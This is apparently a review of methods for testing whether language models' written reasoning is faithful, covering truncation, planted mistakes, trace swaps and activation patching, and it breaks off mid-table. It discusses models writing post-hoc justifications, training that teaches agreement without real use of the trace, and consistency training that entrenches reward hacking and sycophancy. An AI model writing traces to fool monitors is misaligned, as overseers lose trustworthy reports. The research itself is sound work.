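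The training experiments show when this assumption is safe. Wang and colleagues trained three-layer models on two million chains, replacing numbers at random in some of the problems and some of the written steps. They kept the final answer correct for the uncorrupted problem, so a model could learn whether the problem or the written steps better predicted the answer. Models trained on clean data learned to reason stepwise. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because getting the answer from the written step takes one operation and getting it from the problem takes two.

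Two further experiments support that explanation. When the problems had three operations instead of two, models began to skip the written steps only when those steps contained more errors. When the researchers swapped the order, so that the easier expression came first and the harder one served as the written step, the model still took its answer from the easier one. This made it a skip-step model, even though its training data contained no errors.

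A single model can also change how it reasons during training. When 1% of problems and 10% of written steps contained errors, a model first reasoned stepwise and reached about 90% accuracy. In a mixed phase that followed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers whenever the problem and the step disagreed. It finally switched to skip-step reasoning and reached about 99% accuracy. When 10% of both contained errors, training ended in the mixed phase. When 10% of problems and 1% of steps contained errors, the model kept reasoning stepwise. A five-layer model went through the early phases much faster and was skipping steps within 10,000 of its 62,500 training updates. The timing varied with the random seed. The researchers trained only by next-word prediction, so the results may not carry over to large models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs).

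In these models, agreement revealed the switch only when the model made a mistake. One of the paper's measures is how often a chain with a wrong step still ends in the right answer. It stayed near 0 at low noise and rose steeply at about the same point as the causal measure, the share of answers that stay the same after a random change to the step. A wrong step works like an accidental intervention because using the step and bypassing it now lead to different answers. Traces that contain errors are therefore the most useful ones for testers who can only observe a model, although a large model may also reach the right answer by noticing the error.

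Some errors cannot show whether a model used its written steps or skipped them, because both routes lead to the same answer. The paper reports more unfaithfulness on problems with "shortcuts", where numbers wrap round to 0 after 37 and the last operation multiplies by 0, 2 or 19. Multiplying by 0 always gives 0, and multiplying by 19 gives only two possible results. If the three multipliers are equally common, even a model that followed every written step would keep its answer after about half of all random edits, so the result is weak evidence that shortcuts cause models to skip steps.

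### Whether a faithful trace must agree

Suppose the trace stops at "7 x 6 = 42; 50 - 42 =" and the model answers 9. Wang and colleagues' consistency check classifies a correct step followed by a wrong answer as unfaithful. But the model may have used the 42 and subtracted incorrectly. If it makes the same error after we change 42 to 40, it will answer 11, so its answer depends on the trace even though the two disagree. The proof above excludes this case only because the definition of stepwise reasoning requires perfect arithmetic.

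The same check compares the chain with the correct solution, so it also fails a model that writes 41 and correctly derives 9 from it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this kind of trace "an honest record of flawed reasoning". A check for agreement between the trace and the answer would pass it.

Agreement checks also differ in how they treat a change of mind. The judge that Han and colleagues used passes an output that openly corrects its trace. A rule that compares the final answer with the last number in the trace will flag the same output if the correction comes after the trace, even though the text accurately records what happened.

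Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, gave vision-language models a false statement about an image they were asked about, as the start of their reasoning, and let them continue. Closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro often acknowledged the misleading text and sometimes corrected it, and their answers mostly agreed with their reasoning. Several open models gave many right answers after traces that had reached a different conclusion, without commenting on the change.

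Random sampling also produces mismatches. Suppose that after the ticket trace, a model gives the answer 8 a probability of 0.95. If it samples its answer, about one reply in 20 will not match the trace, even though the trace had the same influence on all 20.

So a faithful trace must agree with the answer only under certain conditions:

- The trace implies a single answer once the reader has taken any corrections into account.
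- The rule or judge reads that answer correctly.
- The model carries out any remaining step without a slip.
- The model gives its most probable answer, or the tester allows for sampling.

In practice, these conditions hold approximately. If slips, sampling and scoring errors together account for 5% of outputs, then 95% agreement is no evidence that a model's traces are unfaithful. Agreement of 60% would need another explanation, and an obvious candidate is the direct route, in which the model reaches its answer without using the written reasoning.

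### Agreement as a filter

With that allowance, agreement is useful for finding traces that do not explain the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the open models that were least misled by the false statements also had the highest rates of mismatch, even on ordinary questions without misleading additions. They were probably answering from the image and making little use of their written reasoning. A judge model identified the mismatches by reading finished outputs, and three judges gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of them.

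Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, derive agreement checks from a causal definition of faithfulness. They study models that drive cars. From a camera image, the model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move and a named manoeuvre such as "lane keeping". It then plots the car's path for the next six seconds. They call the model mechanistically faithful if each stage affects the path only through the stages after it. If an experimenter replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right whatever the image shows.

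Because such interventions are generally impractical to train on, they check finished outputs instead. Let R(u, v) be 1 if stage v is consistent with stage u and 0 otherwise. The trace passes if all five checks pass:

F = R(image, scene) × R(scene, justification) × R(justification, manoeuvre) × R(manoeuvre, path) × R(justification, path)

They argue that a mechanistically faithful model always has F = 1 when perfect judges score it. But they say F = 1 doesn't show that a model is mechanistically faithful, because a model can write a fully consistent trace and compute the path without using it.

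The argument that faithfulness guarantees F = 1 assumes that each stage follows sensibly from the one before. A model that reliably turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" would satisfy the causal definition, because the written manoeuvre would fully control the path, but it would fail the check. The causal definition is also too strict for a useful driving model to meet. "Lane keeping" does not specify how the road bends, so the model has to get the shape of the path from the image.

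Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the traces, matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of traces, depending on the check. If its errors were independent across checks and as common on sound traces as on others, a sound trace would pass all five checks only about 56% of the time. Errors on the same trace are probably correlated, which would raise that figure.

The checks still helped locate a mismatch between what the model wrote and how it drove. Before reinforcement learning, the model's written manoeuvre fitted its justification in 95.1% of outputs, but its path fitted the justification in only 43.2%. Judge errors of the size above cannot explain this gap, and finding it required no control over the model's reasoning.

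Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models for consistency. Ordinary training scores each output separately, so it cannot penalise contradictions between answers that each look fine. Judging whether two outputs fit together is also easier than writing the ideal output. For written reasoning, they propose changing the factors that the trace names as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. This test changes the question instead of only comparing the trace with the answer, so a trace written to fit the answer would not automatically pass.

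### What a pass is worth after training

A model trained for trace-answer agreement earns the same reward whether it takes its answer from the trace or writes a trace to suit an answer it already has. Training can therefore raise P(match | not used) towards 1. The last fraction in Bayes' rule then falls towards 1, even on hard questions, and a match is almost no evidence that the model used its trace.

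Foutter and colleagues trained their driving model on a reward that combined accurate driving with the five checks. A smaller model they had trained on Gemini's labels did the checking. On about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, the share of outputs that passed overall rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. Training for accurate driving alone raised it to 43.4%, with a slightly smaller average error in the path (4.17 against 4.32). Gemini also scored these results, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to how Gemini scores consistency. We cannot tell from the score how much of the rest came from models relying on what they wrote.

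They also tested the models on 66 scenes to which they had added a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist. The model trained on the checks gave a fitting explanation and a matching change of path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three. The test changes the image but not the trace, so a model that responded to the cyclist separately in its words and in its steering would still pass.

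In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only correct answers made image models more accurate but made their reasoning less consistent with their answers. Adding a reward for consistency restored it. But when the researchers combined that reward with training examples containing misleading captions and reasoning, training tended to collapse onto shortcuts, and the models gained little robustness. Zhao and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness" but explain that they mean agreement between reasoning and answer, which is weaker than what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by the word.

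Training for other kinds of consistency can reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in specific ways. They then applied seven methods that reward similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. One method, which matches a model's internal activations on prompts with and without a misleading cue, cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 55 percentage points on average. But it increased sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer, by 19 points. Across all methods, only 25% of runs reduced sycophancy.

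They suggest that consistency training tends to remove erratic misbehaviour and strengthen stable misbehaviour. The sycophantic models already habitually agreed with users, so their own outputs were poor examples to learn from. The effect was strong in base models but close to zero on average in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants. None of the seven methods rewarded agreement between a trace and its answer, but the same argument seems to apply to such a reward. A model that habitually writes a justification for an answer it has already chosen is perfectly consistent, so rewarding agreement would not discourage the habit.

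Pres and colleagues accept much of this, writing that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty". They warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in unhelpful ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives. Their main reply is that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more inputs and more kinds of relation. This is plausible for checks that change the question in ways the model cannot predict, but much less plausible for a fixed comparison between a trace and its answer.

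Rewarding dependence on the trace instead of agreement has had mixed results. Yu and colleagues increased dependence with a reward that also covered verifiability, but *Why2Speak* (2026) found no measurable gain in faithfulness. If a model was trained for agreement, a mismatch is still evidence against the trace's faithfulness, with the same allowance for slips and sampling. A match needs support from a test that the training did not reward, such as replacing a written step and checking whether the answer changes to match.

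## Cutting, corrupting and replacing the written reasoning

Anyone who can paste text into a model's context can change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tried four edits: cutting the trace short, adding a mistake to it, replacing it with meaningless filler, and rewording it. They meant each edit to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, and treated none as proof of faithfulness. Later researchers added tests that swap the whole trace or the question.

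The table applies these edits to the ticket question, where the original trace is "7 x 6 = 42; 50 - 42 = 8". It compares two models, one that cannot multiply 7 by 6 without writing it down and one that solves the problem from the question and ignores its trace.

| Edit | What the model sees | Answer if it needs the trace | Answer if it ignores the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, nothing kept | The question alone | A guess | 8 |
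| Early answering, one step kept | "7 x 6 = 42;" | 8 | 8 |
| Added mistake | "7 x 6 = 40;", after which it writes the rest | 10 | 8 |
| Filler tokens | "... ... ..." | A guess | 8 |
| Paraphrase | "Six tickets at 7 each cost 42;", after which it writes the rest | 8 | 8 |
| Trace swap | "8 x 6 = 48; 50 - 48 = 2" | 2 | 8 |
| Question swap | A price of 8 in the question, with the original trace | 8 | 2 |

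If the model follows its written reasoning, the added mistake and the trace swap should each lead to one specific new answer. A tester can therefore apply a strict criterion, flip-to-target, which counts only a change to that answer (10 or 2). Most of the scores below are looser and count any change.

### Early answering

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question and split each trace into sentences, four on average. They gave the model the question with no trace, with the first sentence, with the first two, and so on, and asked each time for the single most likely answer.

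Let m(k) be the share of answers after k of the n sentences that match the answer after all n. Plotting m(k) against the fraction of the trace kept gives a curve, and the score is the area over the curve (AOC). If straight lines join the points, this is

AOC = 1 - (1/n) Σₖ [m(k-1) + m(k)] / 2, with k running from 1 to n

A model that gives its final answer from the start scores 0. Lanham and colleagues took a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, since the later sentences no longer changed the answer.

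On the ticket question, the model that needs its trace makes a wrong guess without it and answers 8 after one or two steps. Its values of m are 0, 1 and 1, so its AOC is 0.25. This is low for a model that needs the first step. If it also needed the second step, it would score 0.75, the maximum for a two-step trace. The AOC therefore depends partly on how early the decisive step comes.

| Question set | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes |
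|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
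| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing a trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on each of the three school science sets. The AOC scores were barely related to how much the trace improved accuracy. For example, LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, but traces raised its accuracy by only one point.

Reasoning models write much longer traces. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at successive points and made the models answer at each one. They compared these forced answers with what a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could infer from the same partial trace. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor needed to read more of the trace. On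 GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers also measured the difference between the rates at which the text and the model's forced answers progressed as the trace got longer. For R1 this was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, so the two progressed at nearly the same rate on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.334 and 0.185, so more than half of the gap remained. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found, across nine smaller open models and seven benchmarks, that traces often continue after the model has settled on an answer.

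*Drop the Act* (2026) calls every step after the correct answer becomes available "performative". By this definition, the subtraction in the ticket trace is performative if the model can already answer 8 after the multiplication, even though the model may still use the subtraction once it has written it. An early forced answer shows that the model could have stopped there, but doesn't show that the remaining text had no effect. The paper similarly distinguishes this "temporal" faithfulness from causal faithfulness.

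### Added mistakes

A model can still answer from the question when its trace is cut short, but a planted mistake makes the trace conflict with the question. Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the trace to contain an error, deleted everything after it, and let the original model write the rest before answering. They calculated the area over the curve (AOC) from how often the original answer stayed the same after a mistake at each point in the trace. If the answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring the trace.

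Scores were higher than for early answering on all eight sets, and the sets ranked in nearly the same order. The researchers estimated that at least 80% of the planted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may have given the model no reason to change its answer, which would lower the scores. Some answers will also change whenever a model rewrites the rest of its trace, even if nothing is wrong with it, which raises the scores. Rewriting from the unaltered sentence would show how many answers change for this reason.

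*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs). Cutting off the end of the trace disrupted their answers less than inserting a wrong value. The paper suggests that the models may finish the reasoning internally when the text stops. A simpler possibility is that a wrong value misleads a model that would otherwise have answered from the question.

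### Scoring the change in probability

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Suppose an edit to the ticket trace lowers the probability of 8 from 0.98 to 0.60. The most probable answer is still 8, so the edit appears to have done nothing. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, instead measure the fall in the log-probability of the original answer a when an edited trace t' replaces the original trace t:

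s = log P(a | question, t) - log P(a | question, t')

Here s = log(0.98/0.60) = 0.49, which means that the edit made the original answer about 1.6 times less likely.

The researchers replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain, such as an unrelated equation, reworded to match the style of the trace. In one version of the score, the model rewrites all the later steps, and in another, those steps stay unchanged. A third version removes the step and everything after it instead of replacing the step. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned for accuracy alone. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require several facts.

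| Question set | Later steps rewritten | Later steps kept | Step and later steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| SVAMP | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.93 |
| StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On GSM8K, removing the rest of the trace made the original answer about 32 times less likely on average, compared with 1.8 times for replacing a step and rewriting what followed. Removal takes away the final calculation as well as the step in question. Keeping the later steps, however, can hide the step's effect. If the ticket trace becomes "7 x 6 = 40; 50 - 42 = 8", the model can still copy the 8 from the end, even if it would have used the product when writing the subtraction.

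Swaroop and colleagues say that rewriting the later steps typically gives higher scores than keeping them, because the trace can then change course. Mistral-7B on SVAMP was an exception, scoring 1.04 with rewriting and 2.05 without. This may be because rewriting also lets a model repair the damage.

The log-probability score does not show which answer became more likely. An edit that makes the model answer 10 can have the same score as one that makes it produce nonsense. When Swaroop and colleagues selected edited traces for training, they discarded those scoring above 8 because they were typically incoherent, and those scoring below 0.5, where the model had usually ignored the edit or corrected itself.

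### Filler tokens and paraphrase

A trace might improve accuracy only because the extra tokens give the network more room to compute, whatever they contain. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with repeated "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for each question. Accuracy was no higher than with no trace, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it was slightly lower. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. The test used one model from 2023, and the result may not hold for current models, which can do much more without written reasoning.

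Later papers also use filler to test whether the answer depends on the trace, by replacing the trace with dots and counting how often the answer changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose this score in *CASE* partly because earlier work had rated it among the more reliable. The score measures something different from Lanham and colleagues' comparison, since an answer can change because the model lost useful reasoning or because the dots disrupted the model.

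Paraphrasing tests whether a model encodes information in its choice of words or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, so that it could not add its own reasoning. They did not paraphrase the ending because it usually states the answer, which a paraphrase would repeat. The original model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. Accuracy hardly changed, so the traces' usefulness probably did not depend on their exact wording.

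An unchanged answer counts as evidence that the trace is faithful in the paraphrasing test, but as evidence against it in the other three tests, so a model that ignores all edits gets contradictory results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the four tests on GPT-2, a weak early model, with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-2 scored 0% for faithfulness on early answering, added mistakes and filler tokens, and 100% on paraphrasing.

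### Swapping the whole trace

A swap replaces the entire trace with one that argues for a different answer, or keeps the trace and replaces the question. Wang, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the replacements, and measured how often the answer changed over M = 500 questions. Let A(q, t) be the model's answer to question q after trace t, and let a prime mark a replacement. The controlled indirect effect (CIE) and controlled direct effect (CDE) are

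CIE = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[A(qᵢ, tᵢ') ≠ A(qᵢ, tᵢ)]

CDE = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[A(qᵢ', tᵢ) ≠ A(qᵢ, tᵢ)]

In the ticket table, the trace swap is an example of the first and the question swap of the second. A model whose answers depended on the question only through its trace would have a high CIE and a CDE of 0. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls such a trace complete, meaning it contains everything in the question that affects the answer.

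The table shows results for three models before any training to make them more faithful. R1-Distill-7B is a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Early answering | Filler tokens | CIE | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Easy | 92.2% | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC Easy | 96.4% | 0.021 | 0.542 | 0.886 | 0.404 |
| R1-Distill-7B, ARC Easy | 85.6% | 0.101 | 0.558 | 0.798 | 0.426 |
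| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 45.0% | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.946 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 52.0% | 0.303 | 0.370 | 0.960 | 0.202 |
| R1-Distill-7B, LogiQA | 26.0% | 0.572 | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.414 |

The first row seems contradictory because Llama hardly used its traces on ARC Easy by the early answering score, yet replacing the trace changed 96% of its answers. Both results make sense if the question and the trace are each enough to produce an answer. Llama answered from the question when the trace was missing, and usually changed its answer when the trace argued for a different one. The two tests can therefore disagree, since a model that doesn't need its trace, which is what truncation tests, may still change its answer when given a different one.

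Another experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues supports this reading. They prevented Llama from attending to the question's text while it wrote its answer, while still letting it attend to the options and the trace. The early answering score on ARC Easy rose from 0.029 to 0.266, but accuracy stayed about the same and the CIE barely changed. The score had apparently been low because Llama could still use the question when the trace was cut short.

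If the replacement trace states its conclusion, a high CIE may only mean that the model copied that conclusion and ignored the argument. Both measures also count any change of answer, even if it is not to the predicted one. If a model followed the trace with a fixed probability whenever the trace and the question conflicted, and otherwise followed the question, its CIE and CDE would add up to 1. Llama's add up to 1.32 on ARC Easy, so either some of its answers followed neither source or it followed DeepSeek's replacement traces more often than its own. Reporting how often the answer changed to the predicted one would help to separate these possibilities.

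### Repaired mistakes

If a model still answers 8 because it detected the planted error, it has taken its trace into account, but a test that checks only the answer counts it as unfaithful.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore examined what models write after an edit. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. Lanham and colleagues had asked for the answer in a new conversational turn, but Jia and Mu did not, because that would encourage the model to solve the problem from scratch. They sorted 21,238 continuations into three groups: those that silently bypass the error ("50 - 42 = 8" in the ticket example), those that correct it ("wait, 7 x 6 is 42") and those that carry it forward ("50 - 40 = 10").

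| Question set | Original accuracy | Silently bypassed | Openly corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On MMLU, more than a third of the continuations corrected the error in writing, as we would want from a model that reads its own reasoning. That figure is uncertain because a judge model separated corrections from silent bypasses, and its classifications depended heavily on its instructions. Of the continuations that had not carried the error forward, it classed between 4.0% and 89.2% as silent bypasses across four versions of the instructions. Human annotators found that the version used for the table overcounted corrections. The table's last column is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer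 was wrong.

Even a silent bypass shows only that the corrupted line had no effect, not that the model ignored its whole trace. If the model writes "50 - 42 = 8" after the corrupted line, it may take its final answer from this new text.

Jia and Mu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and found that it carried fewer errors forward. With the original judge instructions, it appeared to correct more errors openly. If reasoning models are better at checking their work, this kind of test will make them look less faithful as they improve.

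*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) shows how much this problem can distort a conclusion. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o and counted a violation if the final answer stayed nearly the same. He reports violations in 77% of cases and calls the traces "Reasoning Theater", but he also says that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view. If the agent explains why an inserted statement about climate change is false, its trace may well reflect how it reached its answer. The 77% figure also comes from only 30 traces, although the paper describes a set of 500 queries.

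Testers can reduce this problem by reading the reasoning that follows the edit as well as the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's thinking, then checks the rest of the thinking and the final answer separately. A correct answer is much stronger evidence that the model bypassed its written reasoning if that reasoning never fixes the error.

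### Redundant and unfamiliar text

A trace can contain the same information more than once. Suppose the model writes "7 x 6 = 42. Check: 6 x 7 = 42. 50 - 42 = 8". Changing either product alone may leave the answer at 8 because the model can use the other one. Testing each step separately would then suggest that neither product matters, even if changing both would change the answer. This error is especially likely in long traces with a lot of checking.

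The question can also contain the same information as the trace. In one of Swaroop and colleagues' examples, a model has to decide whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. The question says that funerals are somber and typically involve no dancing. The trace repeats these points, and replacing any of its four steps had no measurable effect on the answer. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the model had already determined its answer. But the model may have reasoned from the same facts the trace mentions, taking them from the question instead of the trace.

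Damaged text creates the opposite risk, that an answer changes for reasons unrelated to the missing reasoning. A row of dots in place of an argument is unusual input for a model. In the table of swaps, Qwen3-8B has an early answering score of only 0.021 on ARC Easy, so it seldom needed its trace, yet replacing the trace with dots changed 54% of its answers. Most of those changes probably came from the dots themselves. Lanham and colleagues likewise suggested unfamiliar text as a reason for the small drops in accuracy they saw with filler.

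*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) truncates the reasoning to avoid the problems with altering steps. The truncated text is the model's own, but suddenly demanding an answer in the middle of a thought is unusual too. Boppana and colleagues suggest that their answer prompt may have been unnatural for the models, which could explain why forced answering did worse than reading internal activations in the smaller models. A useful control is to make a harmless edit of the same kind, such as rewording a correct step, and measure how many answers change.

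### Easy questions and accurate models

If a model can answer a question without writing a trace, cutting the trace will usually leave the answer unchanged. The AOC for early answering therefore falls as the model's accuracy without the trace rises, with a correlation of about -0.94 across the eight question sets that Lanham and colleagues used. The test that adds mistakes to the trace ranked the sets in almost the same order, so the two tests give little independent confirmation of each other.

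Accuracy also complicates their best-known finding, that larger models have less faithful reasoning. They compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters by how often a trace changed the answer. Traces changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's on seven of the eight sets, and more often than any other model's on six. On addition problems, traces changed answers less often when the model was larger and, at any given model size, when the sums were easier. They suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters.

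Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison on open models. Llama 2's answers changed less often as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, consistent with the earlier result. In the Pythia family, the turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and correcting for the models' preference for particular answer letters flattened much of the curve.

They doubt that more accurate models necessarily write less faithful traces, because that would mean a capable model that writes convincing explanations reasons differently from people on every task it does well. They suggest that larger models may instead have absorbed the knowledge in the written steps during training and can use it whether or not they write it down. A trace could then describe the model's reasoning correctly even if the model did not need to write it.

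Boppana and colleagues found a related trend in the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models. They could predict the final answer on MMLU-Redux from internal activations earlier in the trace for larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, predictions started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Size and capability increase together here too, so this does not show that size itself makes reasoning less faithful. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes on questions they answer equally well without a trace.

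Jia and Mu argue that difficulty itself affects how much a model relies on its trace. GSM8K differed from their other sets in both difficulty and the type of edit, so they ran further tests to separate the two. In these tests, errors in words carried forward in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while errors in numbers carried forward in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. The type of edit seems to matter more than that on some tasks. In their original tests, errors in words carried forward in only 18.6% to 24.2% of cases on the three calculation tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which include multistep arithmetic.

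A trace can influence the answer even when the question is easy. Llama could answer over 90% of ARC Easy questions correctly, but its answers nearly always changed when the whole trace was replaced with one arguing for a different answer. Gemma, by contrast, rarely carried a single wrong step forward on GSM8K. The two results come from different models and tasks, but a complete argument for another answer is also much harder to dismiss than one wrong step.

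### Whether edits only test self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent, but don't compare the explanation with the internal process that produced the answer. A deceptive model could produce consistent outputs, and a model might use different parameters for its answer and its explanation. Conversely, a model could use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and that it is all anyone can measure so far.

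They also object that the added-mistake test assumes the model needs its trace to answer correctly. Traces improved accuracy only slightly on most of Lanham and colleagues' question sets, so an unchanged answer may mean that the model was "faithful" to the question. This criticism of what testers infer from an unchanged answer is sound, and the repaired mistakes and easy questions above support it. It is much weaker when the answer changes to the one the edited trace implies.

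Suppose the answer to the ticket question changes from 8 to 10 when the written product changes from 42 to 40. The tester compares two outputs, as Parcalabescu and Frank say. But the tester also produced the difference between them by changing the trace and nothing else. In the notation of the first section, with t as the original trace and t' as the edited one, the effect is

P(10 | do(trace = t'), question) - P(10 | do(trace = t), question)

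If this value is close to 1, the text affected the answer. An agreement measure cannot establish that, so calling both kinds of test "self-consistency" hides a difference between them.

The objection is right that the edit does not reveal the internal process. The model may have subtracted 40 from 50, or it may have worked out 8 from the question and added 2 because the written product was 2 too low. Both give 10. Replacing internal activations instead of text can help distinguish such processes. Jia and Mu accordingly limit their claim to how "load-bearing" a trace is, meaning how tightly it constrains what the model writes next, and treat its relation to the internal computation as a separate matter. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) concludes, with similar caution, that a trace is more plausibly connected to the decision when targeted edits reliably change the answer.

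A trace can probably also be faithful without passing these tests. A model that openly corrects a planted error fails the added-mistake test, even though its trace may describe its reasoning well. And a trace can affect the answer without explaining it. If a model writes "It is Tuesday, so the change is 8" and then copies the 8, changing the number to 10 will change the answer, even if the day of the week had nothing to do with how the model got 8.

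## Changing the model's internal state

To find out what the network does with a written 40, researchers leave the text alone and change the numbers the network computes while reading it.

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, a small open model). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from the positions of earlier tokens. Attention and the tokens the model writes out are the only ways information moves from one position to another. So if the 42 in the ticket trace affects the answer, attention at later positions must have copied information from the residual stream at the position of the 42.

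### Activation patching on the ticket question

In activation patching, the experimenter records activations in one run of the model, the source run, and inserts them into another. On the ticket question, this takes four steps:

1. Ask the model about a buyer who pays 50 for eight tickets at 5 each. It writes "5 x 8 = 40", and the experimenter records the residual stream at "40" after one layer, say the eighth.
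2. Give the model the original question with its own trace up to "7 x 6 = 42".
3. As the network processes "42", replace its residual stream after layer 8 with the recorded one. The visible text still contains 42.
4. Let the model write the rest of the trace and answer.

The model should now answer 10 if it uses the product stored at this position, and still answer 8 if it works from the question. This is a flip-to-target test because the experimenter predicted the 10 in advance. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce that exact number.

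One weakness of the example is that the source run also ends in 10. At "40" the model may already have worked out its final answer, and the patch may have carried that answer across instead of the product. Changing the source run so that the buyer pays 60 would fix this. The source run would then end in 20, but a model that received only the 40 would still answer 10.

### A lookup task with predicted answers

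Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this kind of test on reasoning that the models wrote themselves. Each prompt lists facts about invented words, so the model cannot have memorised the answer, and asks it to follow a chain of two to six facts. A two-step item might state that the teacher of Blen is Grun and the neighbour of Grun is Tavo, and ask for the neighbour of Blen's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Grun", "Step 2: Tavo" and "Answer: Tavo".

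For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step gave a different word, such as Dorvik instead of Grun, and recorded the activations where the model wrote Dorvik. They inserted these activations at the position of Grun in the original run and let the model continue. The original prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from Dorvik, so each insertion had one predicted answer. For comparison, they replaced Grun with Dorvik in the text of the same steps, deleted what followed and let the model continue from there. They used only items that the model had originally answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B.

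| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Answers that became the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch at the written step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch at the written step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch at the fact in the prompt, after which the model writes the whole trace again | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Text edit at the written step | 88.2% |

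In another control, the researchers inserted a word that came from an unrelated item and did not appear in the prompt. The model gave that word as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it was not just repeating whatever they inserted. Patches stopped working by layer 20, presumably because information about the word had already reached later positions.

The paper reports how many steps passed one test and failed the other. The remaining counts below follow from its percentages.

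| | Text edit gives the predicted answer | Text edit does not |
|---|---|---|
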